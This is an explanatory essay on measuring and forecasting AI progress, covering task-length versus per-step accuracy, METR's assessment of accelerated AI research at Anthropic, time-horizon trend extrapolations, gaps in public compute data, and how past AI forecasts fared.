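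The link between the two engineers' metrics is a short formula. If a task has *n* independent steps and a system fails each step with probability *ε*, it completes the task half the time when

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *ε*).

For small error rates, this is about 0.69/*ε*, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task. We can apply the formula to two imaginary countries:

| | Earlier | Later |
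|---|---|---|
| Country A, success per step | 90% | 99% |
| Country B, success per step | 80% | 96% |
| Gap | 10 points | 3 points |
| Country A, task length at 50% success | 6.6 steps | 69 steps |
| Country B, task length at 50% success | 3.1 steps | 17 steps |
| Gap | 3.5 steps | 52 steps |

Country B is catching up in accuracy but falling behind in task length. Fogelson and colleagues warn that analysts could therefore read the gap between the United States and China as narrowing or widening, and that the right metric depends on how much each improvement is worth in practice. Accuracy per step may be all that matters for a translation app that handles one sentence at a time, while task length is closer to what the owner of an agent that runs a research project needs.

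The time lag behaves differently from both gaps, growing even while the small developer's accuracy converges with the frontier developer's. With *b* = 4 and *a* = 2, the small developer needs ten years to reach the effective computation that the frontier developer had after five, and twenty years to reach what the frontier developer had after ten.

Export controls that limit a rival's computing power can preserve a lead where performance has no ceiling, but they only delay the rival where it has one. For a dangerous ability such as automating a phishing campaign, most of the harm may become possible once a model passes a threshold, so developers with small budgets will eventually reach that threshold too. Fogelson and colleagues also point out that some rewards go entirely to the leader. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a lead of even a tenth of a point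 is enough to win it.

All of this concerns the long run. The gap on a meek metric first widens and then narrows, so a few years of data can't show whether a metric is meek. The result also assumes that useful algorithms keep spreading to everyone. If the leading companies kept most of their discoveries secret, the others would catch up more slowly. The frontier developer can keep raising its spending only as long as its revenue grows fast enough to pay for it.

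### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an earlier change of pace, in April 2024, with the best ECI score growing almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to each of four measures and compared how well the curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

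Checking curves against new data helps to choose between a straight line and a bend, but the result depends on the scale. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon. In plain hours, even a constant doubling time would have looked like acceleration.

Two companies' indices appear to disagree about the past year. Google's internal General Capability Index, which tracks its own models, has risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organizational investment. That explanation fits Google's conclusion that AI had not significantly accelerated its research as a whole.

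*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside group METR, draws on eleven weeks of work at the company, about 15 staff interviews and a large amount of internal data. Its published case relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks and, in this analysis, unreleased models. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Taking other evidence into account as well, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times.

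Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training computation. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders cannot check the strongest part of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted most of it.

The published figure of 1.9 depends heavily on the analysis. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the combined trend a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

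The data may also contain a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a gain of that size on Anthropic's index. If that was a one-time gain, the old pace should resume afterward. Mowshowitz accepts that this reading is defensible with public models alone, but not after adding the internal ones, which raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with other trend lines and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data well. In that case, progress has sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

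The results from Google and Anthropic are compatible because they concern different companies, and METR's lower figure for all developers suggests that the others sped up less than Anthropic did. The indices also contain different tests, so the difference between a steady rise on one and a steeper rise on the other could partly reflect their scales. If both companies tested both sets of models on the same tasks, outsiders could tell how much of the difference comes from the models. At present, it is more likely than not that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks sped up, but the evidence for a full doubling is much weaker.

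A claim that progress is "twice as fast" also means little without a stated baseline period. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, almost exactly when Epoch AI found that the ECI had started to rise faster. If we multiply METR's 1.4 for all developers by Epoch AI's 1.9, recent progress is about 2.7 times as fast as it was between 2022 and 2024, though this calculation treats the two indices as one scale.

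### What a doubled rate implies

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment. She treats capability as the product of training computation and the efficiency of algorithms, so the growth rate of capability is the sum of their growth rates. If each used to provide half of the growth and only algorithms speed up, they have to improve (2 − 0.5)/0.5 = 3 times as fast to double the total growth rate.

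Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labor and computation for experiments. If the two are equally important and computation follows its earlier trend, labor has to grow by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, so she puts the labor needed at perhaps 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

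The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because squaring magnifies any error in the original estimate. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, algorithms would have to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which would take 3.2 times as much labor, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. People have also badly misjudged how much AI helps them, as in METR's 2025 trial.

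Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a safety commitment to this ratio. The threshold is met if capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version gave a central estimate slightly under two, and that METR derived a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Cotra believes that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 does not show whether it has, because the interval includes 2. The policy would be easier to apply if it also specified the index, the baseline and what to do in such cases.

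### From a trend to a date

Forecasters turn a trend into a date by extending it to a threshold. Take the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is 31.3 times as long. That takes log₂ 31.3 = 4.97 doublings. METR's three doubling times, from trends that start in 2019, 2023 and 2024, give very different dates:

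| Doubling time | Days to a working month | Date reached | Horizon expected in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 976 | July 2028 | 15 hours |
| 130.8 days | 650 | September 2027 | 26 hours |
| 88.6 days | 440 | February 2027 | 56 hours |

All three rows use the same model, formula and set of tasks. They differ only in how far back the trend goes, but the dates are almost a year and a half apart.

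GPT-6 Astra's horizon in September 2026 was about 40 hours, between the last column's values for the two faster trends. This measurement used a newer set of tasks, but it is clear evidence against the slowest trend. About two more doublings would bring the horizon to a working month. At METR's latest pace of roughly 110 days per doubling, AI systems would reach that in spring 2027.

Uncertainty about the starting point also makes the date uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, a forecast that starts from the low end reaches a working month 275 days later than one that starts from the high end. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% would add about 2.3 doublings on a typical curve, or 300 days, so a forecast is incomplete if it doesn't state the success rate.

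The trend also might not continue. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, plots a doubling time of about 3.5 months alongside a scenario in which it returns to seven months by the end of 2026. If time horizons doubled every seven months from 40 hours, AI systems would reach a time horizon of one working month in late 2027 instead of spring 2027.

### How much data the forecasts rest on

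A trend in time horizons continues only if its causes do. Training computation is one of the main causes, so a forecaster might prefer to predict time horizons from computation and then estimate how much computation companies will buy. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to build such a forecast and concluded that the public data could not support it.

The audit covers 62 systems and ends on August 12, 2026. Training computation is known or estimated for 43, and 26 have a time horizon from METR, but only seven have both. All 35 open-weight systems have an estimate of training computation, but none has a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no estimate, including all those released in 2026.

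These seven points are a poor sample for fitting a trend. They cluster in time, and they include none of the newest closed models, which matter most to a forecast. The gaps are not random, because companies decide whether to disclose how much computation they used. A forecaster who drops the incomplete rows assumes that companies that withhold this figure turn computation into ability at the same rate as companies that disclose it.

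Costa also examined the link between the two versions of METR's time horizons. For seven systems measured in both, he fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = *α* + *β* log₂(old horizon).

If *β* were 1, all horizons would have changed by the same factor, and the doubling time would not have changed. Costa estimated the slope *β* at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling of the horizon in the first version therefore corresponds to an increase by a factor of 2^1.206, or about 2.3, in version 1.1.

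That slope accounts for most of the change in METR's doubling times. Dividing the first version's 165 and 109 days by 1.206 gives 137 and 90, close to the 131 and 89 in version 1.1. So a forecaster who charted old horizons for early models with new horizons for late ones would be mixing two scales, and part of the trend would come from the switch.

The slope is uncertain. Leaving out one system at a time gives values from 1.126 to 1.275. With seven systems, the analysis has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a difference of 10% would take 31 systems. Test makers could reduce that number by choosing shared systems across the whole range of ability, instead of using whichever models they happened to retest.

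The comparison between the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, also depends on the scale. For the same six systems, the slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores is 0.976 in log-odds, 1.312 in percentages and 1.984 in logarithms of the percentages. In log-odds, the harder test looks like the old one with a constant added to its difficulty. In percentages, it seems to spread the models further apart. We can't tell from the scores alone which description is correct, and MMLU-Pro also changed the questions and the number of answer options.

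METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. If METR's tasks favor certain models, all 52 results share that bias, so they do not confirm each other as results from independent groups would. Costa chose systems partly for an analysis that needed METR's data, which probably raises METR's share. But few other groups have measured the same models over several years, so forecasters have little to compare METR's trend with.

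### How past forecasts fared

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast she made on January 14, 2026, using time horizons. The best horizon then was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the trend seemed to have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

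By early March, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra decided that her software engineering forecasts were already much too conservative. The new measurement was weak evidence by itself, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no progress since Claude Opus 4.5, and the high end would mean the model had already passed all of Cotra's figures for December.

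METR's November results supported the revision. A horizon of about 40 hours was at the top of her range with a month of the year left. This doesn't make the January forecast bad, since one outcome in five should land above a well-calibrated forecaster's 80th percentile. But a forecaster who had kept to the long-run trend would have predicted less than half the actual value.

Experts also underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

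In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on general forecasting questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion in July.

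The ranking of forecasters deserves some caution because all the forecasts cover the same 18 months, so they are closer to one test than to many. People who always predict fast progress will look skilled in a period of fast progress. If progress slowed, company leaders could easily come last.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are especially hard to grade because a miss can look much larger than the underlying error about ability. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. That miss of 62 percentage points is 3.5 units in log-odds, which corresponds to 17.5 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2. Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI of 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 174 a year later, so a forecaster who misjudged ability by less than a year's progress could miss the score by 62 percentage points. Grading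 forecasts by how many months early or late they were would avoid this distortion, and it would work equally well for scores, horizons and revenue. The superforecasters' revenue forecast was at least five months late.
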